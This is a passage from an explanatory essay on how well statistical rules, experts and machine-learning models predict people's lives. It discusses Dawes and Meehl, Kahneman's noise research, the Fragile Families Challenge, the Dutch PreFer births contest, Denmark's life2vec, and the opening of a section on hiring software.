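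The exact weights matter little because different weightings of the same facts usually rank people similarly. If two facts are unrelated, a score that counts the first double has a correlation of 0.80 with a score that counts the second double. Estimating the best weights also introduces errors. Dawes reports that a regression needs 15 or 20 cases per fact before it predicts new cases better than equal weights. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, cites researchers' estimate that an investor choosing among 50 assets would need five centuries of data before supposedly optimal weights reliably did better than equal shares.

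The admissions result in the last row is weaker than it looks. Dawes could compare the committee's ratings with later performance for only 23 of the 111 students, and the committee had admitted all 23. Their ratings therefore covered a narrow range, which probably lowered the committee's correlation with performance more than the formula's. The studies of first-year grades are fairer comparisons because the judges had not chosen the students.

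A dean who saw correlations of 0.4 for a formula and 0.2 for the committee told Dawes that "twice nothing is nothing". Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so Dawes replied that 16% was better than 4%. He also asked why anyone assumed the other 84% was predictable. A student's career might depend on a love affair, an addiction or joining a research group that falls apart. Narayanan and Kapoor make much the same point about chance, but Dawes concluded that universities should use the formula because their other methods were even worse.

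### Inconsistency as a source of error

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the Nobel prize in economics, believed that the main advantage of algorithms was consistency. He and his colleagues measured "noise", his term for unwanted variation in judgements of the same case, by asking employees at two financial companies, about 70 at one and 50 at the other, to value identical files in dollars. Executives expected two employees' figures to differ by 5% to 10% of their average. The actual differences averaged 48% at one company and 60% at the other, and were about as large among employees with five or more years of experience.

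*Noise*, Sibony and Sunstein's summary of the book they wrote with Kahneman, divides this variation into three kinds. Some judges are harsher than others overall, the same judge varies from day to day, and judges react differently to particular kinds of case. In a study of criminal sentencing, the average sentence was seven years, but two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

Noise reduces accuracy even when people are right on average. For repeated judgements of one case:

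average squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the gap between the average judgement and the correct answer, and noise is the standard deviation of the judgements. Suppose the correct risk for one file is 30%, and judges' estimates average 35% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their average squared error is 5² + 20² = 425.

Now suppose four judges assess the file independently and the court averages their estimates. Some estimates will be too high and others too low, so averaging cancels part of the noise and cuts the variance to a quarter of one judge's, or 20² ÷ 4 = 100. The bias remains because all four judges share it, so the total error is 5² + 100 = 125. A formula that always gives this file a risk of 40% has twice the judges' bias but no noise, so its total error is lower, at 10² = 100.

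Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019) quotes an interview in which Kahneman said that Google reduced the standard deviation of error "at least by a factor of two" by using at least four independent assessments per job candidate. Averaging four fully independent judgements cuts it exactly in half, but the reduction is smaller if the assessors make the same mistakes, for example because a candidate's famous university impresses them all.

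Noise also makes rankings less accurate. Kahneman and colleagues cite a study in which pathologists rated the same biopsies twice, and the two sets of ratings had a correlation of only 0.61. Random variation of that size multiplies a judgement's correlation with the outcome by √0.61, or about 0.78. An expert whose judgements would have a correlation of 0.40 with the outcome without noise would therefore achieve only 0.31.

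This helps explain why the models of judges in Dawes's table predicted better than the judges. Such a model applies a judge's usual weights the same way every time. In the study of neurosis and psychosis, the models did better than 26 of the 29 psychologists they imitated. But random weights did about as well or better, so the judges' weights added little beyond showing whether each fact should raise or lower the prediction.

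Consistency alone doesn't make predictions good, since a formula that gives everyone the same score is useless even though it has no noise. Organisations can reduce noise without algorithms. Sibony and Sunstein suggest averaging several opinions or asking interviewers to rate diligence, experience and other qualities separately. Consistency can also make a mistake worse for the person it affects. An applicant whom a manager at one company misjudges may impress a manager at another, but if both companies use the same software and it wrongly gives her a low score, both will reject her.

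### What scoring by averages decides in advance

Recht accepts Meehl's evidence but argues that statistical rules are more accurate "almost by definition" once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average accuracy. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records and 30 of them reoffend. If everyone receives the same predicted risk p, the average squared error is:

0.3(1−p)² + 0.7p² = 0.21 + (p−0.3)²

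The error is lowest when p equals 0.3, the group's actual rate. An expert who knows only what is in the record cannot tell which 30 will reoffend, so she will usually score worse if she gives some defendants a higher risk and others a lower one. Recht shows that under any scoring method of this kind, the best prediction depends only on the group's rate. He calls this "metrical determinism" because the choice of measure determines which method is best.

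An expert can beat a statistical prediction by noticing a fact missing from the data. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Meehl accepted that experts notice such facts, but wanted to count how often the exceptions they made turned out to be right. Dawes added that exceptions harm other people. A university that admits someone with a low score because of a special talent must reject someone with a higher score, who might have had an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for.

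The studies are still informative despite Recht's argument, because his proof concerns a rule that uses the true rates. A real rule estimates them from past cases, which may be too few or out of date. The proof therefore does not guarantee that Burgess's simple count would do as well as psychiatrists, or that equal weights would predict grades better than people did. The proof also allows some mistakes to count more than others, so a court could treat a wrongful detention as ten times as bad as a wrongful release.

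Recht's stronger objection is that the score leaves out some good reasons for a decision. A doctor or judge may consider benefits that nobody recorded, and a patient cares more about her own case than about the average. He also warns that following rules can weaken expertise. An agency that decides thousands of cases still has to consider averages, because letting staff override the score also helps some people and harms others.

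*The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) argues that this research cannot justify forcing doctors to follow guidelines. Most of the studies tested definite predictions, such as whether a patient has an illness, rather than estimates of probability, but treatment may depend on whether the risk is 10% or 40%.

### Decisions that need only a forecast

Economists have added an account of where prediction is most useful. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, contrast the umbrella decision that *Against Predictive Optimization* also describes with a ruler's decision whether to pay for a rain dance. The ruler needs to know whether dancing causes rain. If X is the action, Y the outcome and π the payoff, the effect of the action on the payoff is:

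dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X)

The term ∂π/∂X is the direct value of the action X. This value often depends on the outcome Y, so estimating it requires a prediction. For example, an umbrella is worth carrying only if it rains. The term ∂Y/∂X is how much the action changes the outcome, and estimating it requires evidence about causes. Carrying an umbrella doesn't change whether it rains, so in that case the term is zero and a forecast is enough.

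Kleinberg and colleagues use hip and knee replacement as their example. Recovery takes months, so the operation does little good for someone who will soon die of something else. They studied 98,090 American Medicare patients who had the surgery in 2010. They trained a model on two-thirds of them, using 3,305 facts from earlier insurance claims, and tested it on the rest. Overall, 4.2% of patients died between one and twelve months after surgery. Among the 1% with the highest predicted risk, 43.5% did. The paper's text gives 56% for this group, but the 43.5% in its results table is consistent with its statement that the group had 10% of the futile operations.

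They then simulated giving the operations planned for the riskiest 10% of patients to eligible patients with typical risk. Across Medicare, this would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million. But even in this favourable case, most of the patients who would have to wait, 38,533 of them, would have lived long enough to benefit from surgery. Some of the operations may also have followed fractures, which cannot wait.

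Kleinberg and colleagues also treat lending, choosing which young people to help, and pretrial release as prediction problems, although jail can itself change what a defendant does next.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, call human judgement "typically such a low bar" that algorithms can easily do better. Their examples come from pretrial release (including a study of New York bail decisions), medical testing, workplace inspections and college courses. In each, they estimate an "infinite" return on public money, meaning that the government would save more than it spent while the public also benefited. Several of these estimates depend on assumptions about how officials would respond to the tool. They limit their argument to carefully built algorithms, and conclude that governments should test more of them rather than adopt them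 widely straight away.

### Whether biased software is easier to repair

Defenders also argue that bias is easier to find and correct in an algorithm than in a person. Mullainathan (2019), in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, compares two studies he worked on. In one, researchers sent employers similar résumés under names such as Jamal and Brendan and found racial discrimination. They could not tell which companies were responsible, and training people to overcome their biases has had modest effects at best. The other study found that Optum's health-cost algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. The researchers and the manufacturer each built a prototype that would correct the bias, and many health systems accepted the researchers' offer of free help.

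In a separate paper, Kleinberg, Ludwig and Mullainathan argue that algorithms could make discrimination much easier to detect "with the right safeguards in place". An outsider can test thousands of hypothetical applicants on a program, which would be impossible with a manager, but only if the company gives access to the program or its records. The researchers in the health study had patient data to compare with the scores, and the manufacturer cooperated.

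Opponents also question whether repair is the right goal. Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) described a growing group of critics who thought AI had no place in some high-stakes decisions. Communications of the ACM's *Keeping Algorithms Fair* quotes Mullainathan's reply that a biased algorithm should make people "even be more worried" about existing human decisions. His argument makes sense when an algorithm has learned its bias from those decisions, but the bias in Optum's algorithm came largely from using cost as the target.

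### The dispute over lotteries

Inzlicht's sharpest attack is on Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that institutions sometimes use lotteries. He imagines a parole board drawing prisoners' names from a hat and says that refusing to predict makes decisions arbitrary rather than fair. He concedes in a footnote that the book proposes lotteries only after an initial selection, but replies that any such selection assumes some ability to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject lotteries for setting bail, so the parole example does not fairly represent their position.

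The two sides are closer than Inzlicht's example suggests. He accepts lotteries where fairness is the main goal or prediction barely works, and mentions research grants as a possible case. The remaining question is how much would be lost by using a lottery to choose among qualified people.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 university places, and their scores have a correlation of 0.4 with later performance. If both follow a bell curve, the 100 highest scorers would perform on average 0.70 standard deviations better than all applicants. The figure would be 0.56 if the university held a lottery among the top 200, and 0.32 if it held one among the top 500. The narrower lottery loses a fifth of the benefit of selection, and the wider one loses more than half. If the correlation were 0.1, the three figures would be 0.18, 0.14 and 0.08, and a university might well accept the loss in order to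 be open about the uncertainty in its selections.

### Lending and cash aid

Lenders have long used credit scoring to estimate, from a borrower's financial record, whether they will repay. Dawes describes a related test in which 43 loan officers judged which 30 of 60 companies would go bankrupt within three years. On average, the officers misclassified 26% of the companies. The error rate was about 22% for regressions and 20% for the ratio of each company's assets to its liabilities. Only nine officers did better than that ratio. These error rates would not apply to personal loans, because half the companies in the test failed, a far higher share than among ordinary borrowers.

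A newer example comes from Togo, where the government used phone data to choose who would receive cash during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) surveyed phone users about their living standards and trained a model to estimate poverty from their phone use. The programme could pay 29% of people in the 100 poorest districts, so the researchers checked how many of the poorest 29% each targeting method would miss. They also simulated a national programme.

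| Method | AUC, rural programme | Poorest people missed, rural programme | Poorest people missed, national simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.50 | 70% | 71% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 0.57 | 68% | 60% |
| Living in the poorest districts (cantons) | 0.59 | 67% | 52% |
| Belonging to the poorest occupations | 0.61 | 59% | 48% |
| Living in the poorest larger regions (prefectures) | 0.64 | 61% | 55% |
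| Machine learning on phone data | 0.70 | 53% | 50% |

For every 1,000 phone users in the rural programme, the government would pay about 136 of the 290 poorest if it chose recipients using the model, compared with 113 if it chose by larger region. Using the model would still miss more than half of those 290, and more than half of the payments would go to people outside the poorest 29%. People without phones could not receive the money. In the national simulation, paying all farm workers did slightly better than using the model.

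The model did well partly because its data were recent. When the data or the model was about 18 months old, precision fell by 10% to 14%, and the model lost nearly all its advantage over choosing by place. Detailed household surveys would have been more accurate, with an AUC of up to 0.85 in the national simulation, but Togo had no register of such data and no time to create one. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of the field, describes a similar test in Afghanistan, where phone data identified very poor households with an AUC of 0.68, slightly below the 0.73 for a list of their possessions.

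Lending and targeting cash aid both suit statistics unusually well. Repayment is close to what a lender cares about, and measured living standards are close to the need that cash aid is meant to meet. Both tasks also provide many similar cases to learn from, and lenders find out fairly soon whether an approved borrower has stopped paying. Togo's model estimated how poor people already were rather than forecasting, so it offers little evidence about predicting someone's future.

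The Togo model's AUC of 0.70 was only slightly above the PSA's 0.678, but its false positives did far less harm than a wrongful detention. People who were wrongly flagged as being among the very poorest received roughly $10 every two weeks.

### From simple formulas to commercial AI

Most of the evidence from Burgess to Grove concerns simple rules. Narayanan accepted in his 2019 notes that such rules often predict better than trained experts, so Meehl's conclusion does not refute the snake-oil critique. That conclusion supports tools like the PSA much more directly than it supports hiring software that analyses video with a secret model.

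Inzlicht extends this research to AI by describing AI as a faster version of the formulas studied, and a less biased one when designed well. His example of an algorithm is a sheet for scoring graduate applicants on grades, research experience and other qualities, then adding up the weighted scores. Evidence that such a sheet predicts better than a professor does not show whether AI predicts better than the sheet.

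Dawes's results suggest that complex models often have little room to improve on simple ones, because even random weights did well. Ludwig and colleagues mention a model for predicting police misconduct that was only modestly better than counting officers' past incidents. But a complex model can sometimes add something, as in Togo's rural programme, where machine learning did clearly better than phone spending alone and somewhat better than the best rule based on place or occupation.

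An employer considering a commercial tool therefore needs to compare it with a good simple rule as well as with its own interviewers. Kahneman and colleagues describe making such a rule by choosing six to eight facts clearly related to the outcome, putting them on a common scale and weighting them equally. This requires no data on past outcomes. The employer would still need to record how its new workers perform, or it would not know whether its own rule worked either.

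## How far individual lives can be predicted

Dawes asked why anyone assumed that the variation his formulas left unexplained was predictable. Social scientists have since studied how predictable people's lives are by giving researchers detailed records of them, withholding what happened next, and measuring how well anyone can forecast it. The results test the critics' claims that complex models add little to simple rules and that no method can predict life outcomes well.

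### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Princeton sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues ran the Fragile Families Challenge in 2017 and published the results in 2020. They used a long-running study of children born in large American cities between 1998 and 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Interviewers had spoken to the families when the children were born and again at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15, and had questioned some teachers and visited some homes.

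Contestants received the records up to age 9, about 13,000 facts on each of 4,242 families, and tried to predict six outcomes at age 15. Two were the teenager's school grades and "grit", a measure of perseverance. The other four were whether the family had been evicted, how much material hardship it had suffered, whether the main carer had lost a job, and whether the main carer had taken part in job training. The age-15 data were not yet public, so nobody could adjust a model to fit the answers.

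The Challenge drew 160 teams. According to the philosophers of science Freiesleben and Zezulka in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the best models had an R² of 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for job loss. The best entries only modestly outperformed a regression with four inputs chosen by an expert. Luck partly determined which team came first. When the organisers repeatedly resampled the families used for scoring, the winner for grades changed more than half the time.

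In 2024, Ian Lundberg, Salganik and colleagues published a follow-up based on interviews with 40 of the families, focusing on teenagers whose grades the models had predicted badly. They found three kinds of missing information. Some survey answers were too coarse or were recorded wrongly. Some important facts were not in the survey, such as one girl's support from people outside her immediate family, which helped explain why her grades were better than predicted. Some events that affected grades happened after the survey.

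A better questionnaire could fix the first two problems. A questionnaire given at age 9 can't record what happens at 12, but a new interview at 14 could. Forty interviews can show what kinds of causes the models missed, but not how much of the error each kind produced.

### From six outcomes to 484

The organisers might by chance have chosen six unusually unpredictable outcomes. To test this, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15. The team, which included Salganik, started with every variable in the main age-15 file and removed those that would be hard to compare, such as questions that only some families had to answer.

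For each outcome, a program tried up to 340 combinations of ways to scale the data, choose inputs and build a model. The models ranged from regressions to neural networks, and the program tried different settings for each, for a total of as many as 15,160 models per outcome. With so many attempts, some model will do well by luck. The researchers therefore divided the families into five groups, chose the best model using four of them and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this until they had tested on every group.

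The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average for everyone. A few outcomes were much more predictable.

| Outcome at age 15 | R² of the chosen model |
|---|---|
| Main carer married to the child's other parent | 0.63 |
| Height | 0.62 |
| Body mass index | 0.59 |
| Skin colour, as rated by the interviewer | 0.58 |
| Weight | 0.56 |
| Household income | 0.53 |
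| *Median of all 484 outcomes* | *0.03* |

The rest of the top ten were other measures of height and weight.

If a well-calibrated model of a yes/no outcome has an R² of 0.03, its average predicted risk for people who will have the outcome is only three percentage points higher than for everyone else. As with the PSA, such predictions could still be useful for some decisions.

A complex model with low accuracy may still be worth using if a simple one does even worse. Cantrell and colleagues therefore also measured skill, an idea from weather forecasting. It is how much better a model does than a simple baseline, such as assuming that tomorrow's weather will be the same as today's. Here skill was the R² of the chosen model minus the R² of a regression on the single fact most closely related to the outcome.

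Median skill was 0.01 overall and only 0.06 among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35. The one-input regression did better than the chosen model for 31% of outcomes. That regression was always among the program's options, but the program sometimes chose a more complex model that then did worse on new families.

Height at 15 seemed to be an exception, with skill of 0.29. The chosen model had an R² of 0.62, compared with 0.33 for the one-input regression, which used the child's sex. The researchers then added a second input by hand, the child's height at 9 relative to other children of that age, and the regression's R² also reached 0.62. The complex model had learned that boys are taller at 15 and that tall children tend to become tall teenagers, both of which are common knowledge. A vendor can similarly make its product look impressive by comparing it with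 a weak benchmark.

Many of the 484 outcomes behind the median of 0.03 are things no institution would want to predict, such as how many school days a teenager eats breakfast and whether the home was dark inside when the interviewer visited. Household income, which a lender or welfare office might care about, was far more predictable than most. The researchers used only half of the families, 2,121, and kept the other half for a final check. Each model could use at most 50 of more than 15,000 inputs. A specialist working on a single outcome might do better, although the automated program did about as well as the Challenge's winners on the outcomes that both studies predicted.

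Teenagers may also be unusually hard to predict. The median R² was 0.11 for outcomes about parents alone and 0.02 for outcomes about the teenager alone. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a study of people in their 40s in which R² reached 0.53 for hourly wages, though total income and employment were still hard to predict. Broad measures were also easier to predict than answers to single questions, with a median R² of 0.06 compared with 0.02, because random variation in individual answers partly cancels out. A school could therefore probably predict a student's overall grades better than her mark in one subject.

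### Predicting births in the Netherlands

A contest called PreFer gave researchers much more data. In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (2026), Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues describe how 147 researchers used information up to 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Births suit this test because official records capture nearly all of them and demographers already know a lot about their causes.

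In the first part of the contest, 41 teams used a survey that covers work, health, personality, relationships and plans for children. The outcome was known for 1,382 people. In the second part, 12 teams used government registers covering all 5.9 million residents in the age range. The registers include details of their income, education, housing and family ties, in many cases back to the mid-1990s.

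| | Survey | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| Had a child within three years | 22% | 15% |
| Recall of the best model | 66% | 64% |
| Precision of the best model | 91% | 55% |
| F1 of the best model | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| F1 of a regression on plans for children | 0.64 | No data on plans |
| F1 of a regression on basic demographic facts | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| F1 from flagging everyone | 0.36 | 0.26 |

The best models in both parts were ensembles of decision trees, an established method that adds together many small sets of yes/no rules. They missed about a third of the people who had a child. In the registers, nearly half of the people the best model predicted would have a child did not have one.

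The best models had about three times the F1 of the demographic regression, which used age, sex, education, partnership and existing children, but the comparison somewhat favoured the more complex models. F1 depends on the threshold for flagging someone, and several teams chose theirs to maximise it, while the organisers gave both regressions a fixed threshold of 50%. Probably few people have at least a 50% chance of a birth based on these demographic facts alone, so that regression would flag hardly anyone.

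A rule that flags everyone has a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the base rate. In the registers its F1 is 2 × 0.15 ÷ 1.15, or 0.26, which is higher than the regression's 0.19. The rule also beats the regression in the survey. Lowering the regression's threshold to zero would turn it into this rule, so the regression must do at least as well at its best threshold. The best models' F1 was therefore at most about 2.3 times that of a properly tuned demographic regression in the registers and 2.1 times in the survey, which is still a large gain.

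The best model's advantage shrinks when the benchmark includes a strong predictor. A regression that used only people's answers about whether and when they planned to have children had an F1 score of 0.64. The best model scored 19% higher, and only 38% of the entries beat the regression. The fixed threshold may have lowered this benchmark's score too. The test group had only 395 people, so the best model's true F1 score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.68 to 0.83.

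### Whether more data or newer methods help

The registers covered thousands of times as many people as the survey, but the best register model did no better than the survey model. Part of the difference in F1 came from the lower base rate in the registers. When Sivak and colleagues adjusted the survey data to match that rate, the survey model's F1 fell to 0.63, close to the register model's 0.59. For the same people, the register model's predictions had a larger average squared error than the survey model's.

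The survey's advantage came largely from asking people what they planned. When the researchers retrained two of the survey models without those questions, accuracy fell substantially, and nothing else in the data made up for it. An agency with millions of administrative records may therefore lack the most important information, which is what people plan to do. It could ask them, but defendants and people claiming benefits, unlike survey volunteers, have reasons to answer less than truthfully.

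Larger samples helped up to a point. The best register model had an F1 of only 0.50 when trained on a sample as small as the survey's, compared with 0.59 when trained on about 4 million people. Most of that gain came from the first 100,000. The survey model's improvement slowed after about 1,000 people, but the researchers could test it with only 1,688, so nobody knows how well it would do with 100,000. Different kinds of data were more helpful. Adding the register model's predictions to the survey model raised its F1 from 0.63 to 0.68 among people who had both.

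Two teams tried newer methods on the registers. One adapted a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, to read each person's life as a sequence of events. The other turned the records into ordinary language and used them to train a large language model further for this task. Both had an F1 of 0.57, slightly below the decision trees. Combining the best models did not help either, and the top five all missed the same 21% of people who had a child.

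These results are evidence against the idea that a better algorithm would have found much more in the same records, but they don't rule it out. The teams finished in October 2024, so their language model is now more than two years old. Each team could submit only one set of register predictions, and the teams had limited computing power and no access to data on prescriptions, medical treatment or health care costs.

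### A ceiling set by chance

Even someone who knew everything about a couple's plans could not predict which month they would conceive. If couples with identical records all start trying on the first day of the three-year window, and each has a 5% chance of conceiving each month, the probability that a couple does not conceive in 27 months is 0.95²⁷, or 25%. Later conceptions would usually lead to a birth after the window ends, so a quarter of these couples would have no child in time.

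Sivak and colleagues used this kind of randomness to estimate the best score anyone could achieve. They created a large simulated population with the same mix of ages, partnership statuses and plans for children as 1,231 women in the survey. Everyone who had a partner and wanted a child tried to conceive continuously, and nobody changed their mind. The simulation drew each conception and miscarriage at random, using probabilities from medical research. It also included a few births to people who did not plan to have a child, to represent failed contraception.

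The researchers then fitted a regression to the simulated lives using age, partnership and plans. Only these facts and chance mattered in the simulation, so any remaining errors were due to chance. The regression's F1, and so the ceiling on prediction, depended on the share of births that came from failed contraception. If the share was 1%, the ceiling was 0.94 for the survey and 0.96 for the registers. If it was 17%, the estimated share of all Dutch births that are unplanned, the ceilings fell to 0.86 and 0.88.

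The best survey model scored 0.76, well below either ceiling. Reaching the ceiling would mean raising recall from 66% to between 83% and 99% without losing precision. All the rounds of the survey contest combined raised recall from 58% to 66%.

The ceiling depends on the simulation's assumptions. Some couples conceive more easily than others, and the simulation treats much of this difference as luck. Genetic or medical tests might one day predict part of it, which would raise the ceiling. Including break-ups, lost jobs and changes of mind, which the simulation leaves out, would lower it. Sivak and colleagues think they have probably underestimated the role of chance overall. The method is also hard to apply to other outcomes. Doctors have good estimates of the monthly chance of conception, but nobody has comparable figures for the chance that someone will meet a bad influence or quarrel with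 a manager.

### What life2vec's 78% means

The best-known evidence for more optimism comes from Denmark. In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) noted that the Challenge had suggested practical limits to prediction, but argued that highly detailed records give a different picture. They took registers of work and hospital visits from 2008 to 2015 and turned each event, such as a month's pay in a particular job or a diagnosis, into a short sentence in an artificial language. Their transformer model, life2vec, first learned how lives usually unfold by filling in missing words and spotting events in the wrong order. It then learned to predict who would die in the four years from January 2016.

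Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?* reported that life2vec was more than 78% accurate for people aged 35 to 65. The figure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of deaths that the model identified and the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged, so it does not mean that the model was right about 78 people in every 100. Predicting that everyone survives scores 50%. The supplement to the published article, *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2023), compares several models on this measure.

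| Model | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| life2vec | 78.8% | 0.44 |
| Recurrent neural network, given the same sequences | 77.8% | 0.40 |
| Plain neural network, given counts of events | 76.8% | 0.35 |
| Regression, given counts of events | 63.9% | 0.20 |
| Life table, using age and sex | 55.5% | 0.16 |
| Random guessing | 49.6% | 0.13 |

These figures also allow a rough estimate of life2vec's error rates. Random guessing has an F1 of 0.13 when 7% or 8% of a group has the outcome, so about that share of the test group must have died. Given that share, life2vec's scores imply that it identified about 69% of the deaths and wrongly flagged about 12% of the survivors, so about a third of the people it flagged died.

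Precision would probably be lower in the general population. The test used a "semi-random" sample of 100,000 people, which probably contained a higher share of deaths than is normal at that age. If only 2% of people died, the same error rates would give a precision of about 11%. Christina Silcox, a digital health researcher at Duke University, told Scientific American that she would not quit her job based on such a prediction.

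Still, life2vec did much better than the regression, the clearest success for complex models among these studies. This counts against Narayanan's claim that complex models are not substantially better than simple scores. But most of the gain did not depend on treating a life as a sequence. The plain neural network, given the same event counts as the regression, closed 87% of the gap between the regression and life2vec in balanced accuracy and 60% of the gap in F1.

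A stronger simple benchmark might have narrowed the gap further. The life table used only age and sex, while the regression had to assign weights to about 2,000 different counts. Savcisens and colleagues did not compare life2vec with a short formula based on, for example, age and a recent cancer diagnosis. As the height example shows, one well-chosen fact can change such a comparison considerably.

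There were some deaths that none of the models could predict. Savcisens and colleagues looked at five people who died even though life2vec had placed them among or close to those most likely to survive. Two had accidents, two had cancer and one had a heart attack. The model also identified fewer of the deaths that happened later in the four-year period, as one would expect if new events keep changing people's prospects.

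The developers of life2vec never offered it as a tool for decisions about individuals, and the rules for using the Danish data forbid that. One of them, Sune Lehmann, told Communications of the ACM that he spent a planned holiday correcting misconceptions, including a newspaper's claim that life2vec could predict death with "eerily exact accuracy". The transformer in the Dutch contest was a version of life2vec, and Savcisens co-wrote that study. The transformer did not beat decision trees at predicting births in the Netherlands, although life2vec had clearly beaten its benchmarks at predicting deaths in Denmark.

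### Whether anyone can know the limits

Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling any outcome unpredictable. They divide the gap between a prediction and what happens into several parts:

actual outcome = current prediction + gain from better inputs + gain from measuring the outcome better + gain from a better model + chance

Researchers can reduce every source of prediction error except chance. But they see only the total error, so they cannot tell how much of it comes from chance unless they know that their data and model are perfect. A poor result with today's records therefore shows only that the outcome is hard to predict from those records. Yan and Rahal add that the role of chance depends on the question. It is easier to predict how someone will vote in the next election than three elections from now, and easier to predict whether someone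 will have a child than when.

This is a good reply to the claim in *AI Snake Oil* that predictive AI "will likely never work", if the claim covers all future data and methods. It doesn't support vendors who say more data will solve the problem, because nobody knows how much of the remaining error more data could remove. A court that buys a tool this year also has to use it with the records available now. PreFer's simulation also shows that researchers can sometimes use outside knowledge, in that case medical research on conception, to estimate part of the role of chance.

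Freiesleben and Zezulka reach a similar conclusion about the Challenge. To show that lives are inherently unpredictable, researchers would have to rule out two other explanations for the low scores. First, the models may have been too limited, or the sample too small, to find the patterns in the data. The 160 teams tried many methods, but they had about three times as many facts about each family as they had families. Second, information may have been missing or badly measured, and the interviews with 40 families found examples of both.

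The two philosophers accept the narrower conclusion that predictions from the data normally available are very likely to be poor, though often better than chance. They think this holds especially for young and marginalised people, who are also common in the welfare and criminal justice systems, where many predictive tools operate.

### Shorter forecasts and newer models

The Challenge and its 2026 successor tested predictions made six years ahead. Many tools in social services predict only weeks or months ahead, and Cantrell and colleagues expect accuracy to be higher over such periods because less can happen in between. This seriously limits what their results can show about products in use. But a short period does not guarantee accurate predictions. The PSA covers only the time until a case ends, yet its R² in New Mexico was only about 0.07.

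The researchers also had an advantage in training and testing their models on children of the same age in the same years. A working tool is trained on past cases and scores later ones, by which time the economy, the law or police practice may have changed. Agencies also tend to have records on more people but with less detail about each. Together, these differences could make a real tool more or less accurate than the models in the study.

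Newer methods may do better. One is TabPFN, which Cantrell and colleagues did not test. Its developers train it in advance on many different tables of data so that it can make predictions from a small new one, which might suit a survey of 2,000 families. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) train an existing language model further on life histories from long-running surveys, written out as text. They suggest that what the model has already learned about how lives usually go could make up for a small sample. They evaluate it on 18 tasks, some of which test reasoning about a life history rather than forecasting.

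The Dutch language model relied on a similar idea and did no better than decision trees, but one model tested on one outcome is weak evidence. Varun Satish, Salganik, Kapoor and others have written a study of language models for predicting life outcomes, which is now under journal review. Several of these researchers work closely with the critics. Kapoor co-wrote the Dutch study, and Narayanan co-wrote the original Challenge paper. Results from other groups would therefore be useful too, although the Challenge and PreFer let outside teams try to prove the pessimists wrong.

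### What would settle the question

A fair test of whether complex models predict better than simple ones would make the simple benchmark as strong as possible. An expert would choose its inputs, including an earlier measurement of the same outcome or a direct question about people's plans. Researchers would tune its threshold the same way as the complex model's, or use a measure that needs no threshold, such as R² or AUC. The life2vec results suggest that early death is a good outcome to test first.

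To find out how much the forecast period matters, researchers could predict the same outcome for the same people one month, one year and six years ahead. If accuracy were high at one month and fell steeply after that, the Challenge's results would be weak evidence about short-term tools. If accuracy were already low at one month, the main problem would be missing information or chance rather than the length of the forecast period. Researchers could then add one type of data at a time, such as health records or interviews, to help estimate how much of the error comes from missing information.

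The Dutch government keeps updating its registers, so the test can be repeated. Sivak and colleagues propose running the same contest on later groups of residents. If the best F1 rose from 0.59 to about 0.85, close to the estimated ceiling, that would show that births can be predicted well. If it stayed near 0.59 despite better models and richer data, that would support the critics. Re-arrest, job performance and dropping out would each need a separate test.

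## Whether hiring tools predict job performance

Vendors of hiring software promise to forecast job performance, which neither the Fragile Families Challenge nor PreFer tested. Outsiders have tested several commercial products and found that the same person can get quite different scores. Some researchers, including vendors' own staff, have compared scores with outcomes after hiring and found that certain job tests and scored interviews have modest predictive power, but few products have public evidence of this kind.

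### How an application becomes a score

| Product | What the software receives | How it produces a score | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored video interview | Recorded answers to set questions | A trained model weights the words and, in some products, the voice and facial expressions | Interviewers' ratings, personality traits or the performance of current staff |
| Game | Choices and reaction times in short puzzles | A model compares them with the play of current staff | Performance reviews, sales or time in the job |
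| Personality profile | A résumé, LinkedIn page or tweets | A model estimates traits from the text and compares them with an ideal profile | Personality traits |
| Résumé ranking | A résumé and a job advertisement | A program or language model rates how well they match | Often no outcome at all |

The last step is usually to apply a cutoff score. *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), from the ICO, the British data protection regulator, describes a typical case. The employer's system looks for certain words, skills or qualifications and scores the application. High scorers go on to an interview with the hiring manager, while the employer may reject people below the cutoff before a recruiter reads their applications.

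A vendor that builds a custom model starts with the employer's records. The employer chooses an outcome, such as sales, and asks its current staff to play the games or answer the questions. The model learns which responses go with better results. Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, point out that many companies keep poor records of performance and that supervisors' reviews can be biased against minorities. They also point out that a model trained on existing staff will favour people who resemble them. They add that ordinary hiring has much the same problems, and that nobody has an objective measure of a good employee.

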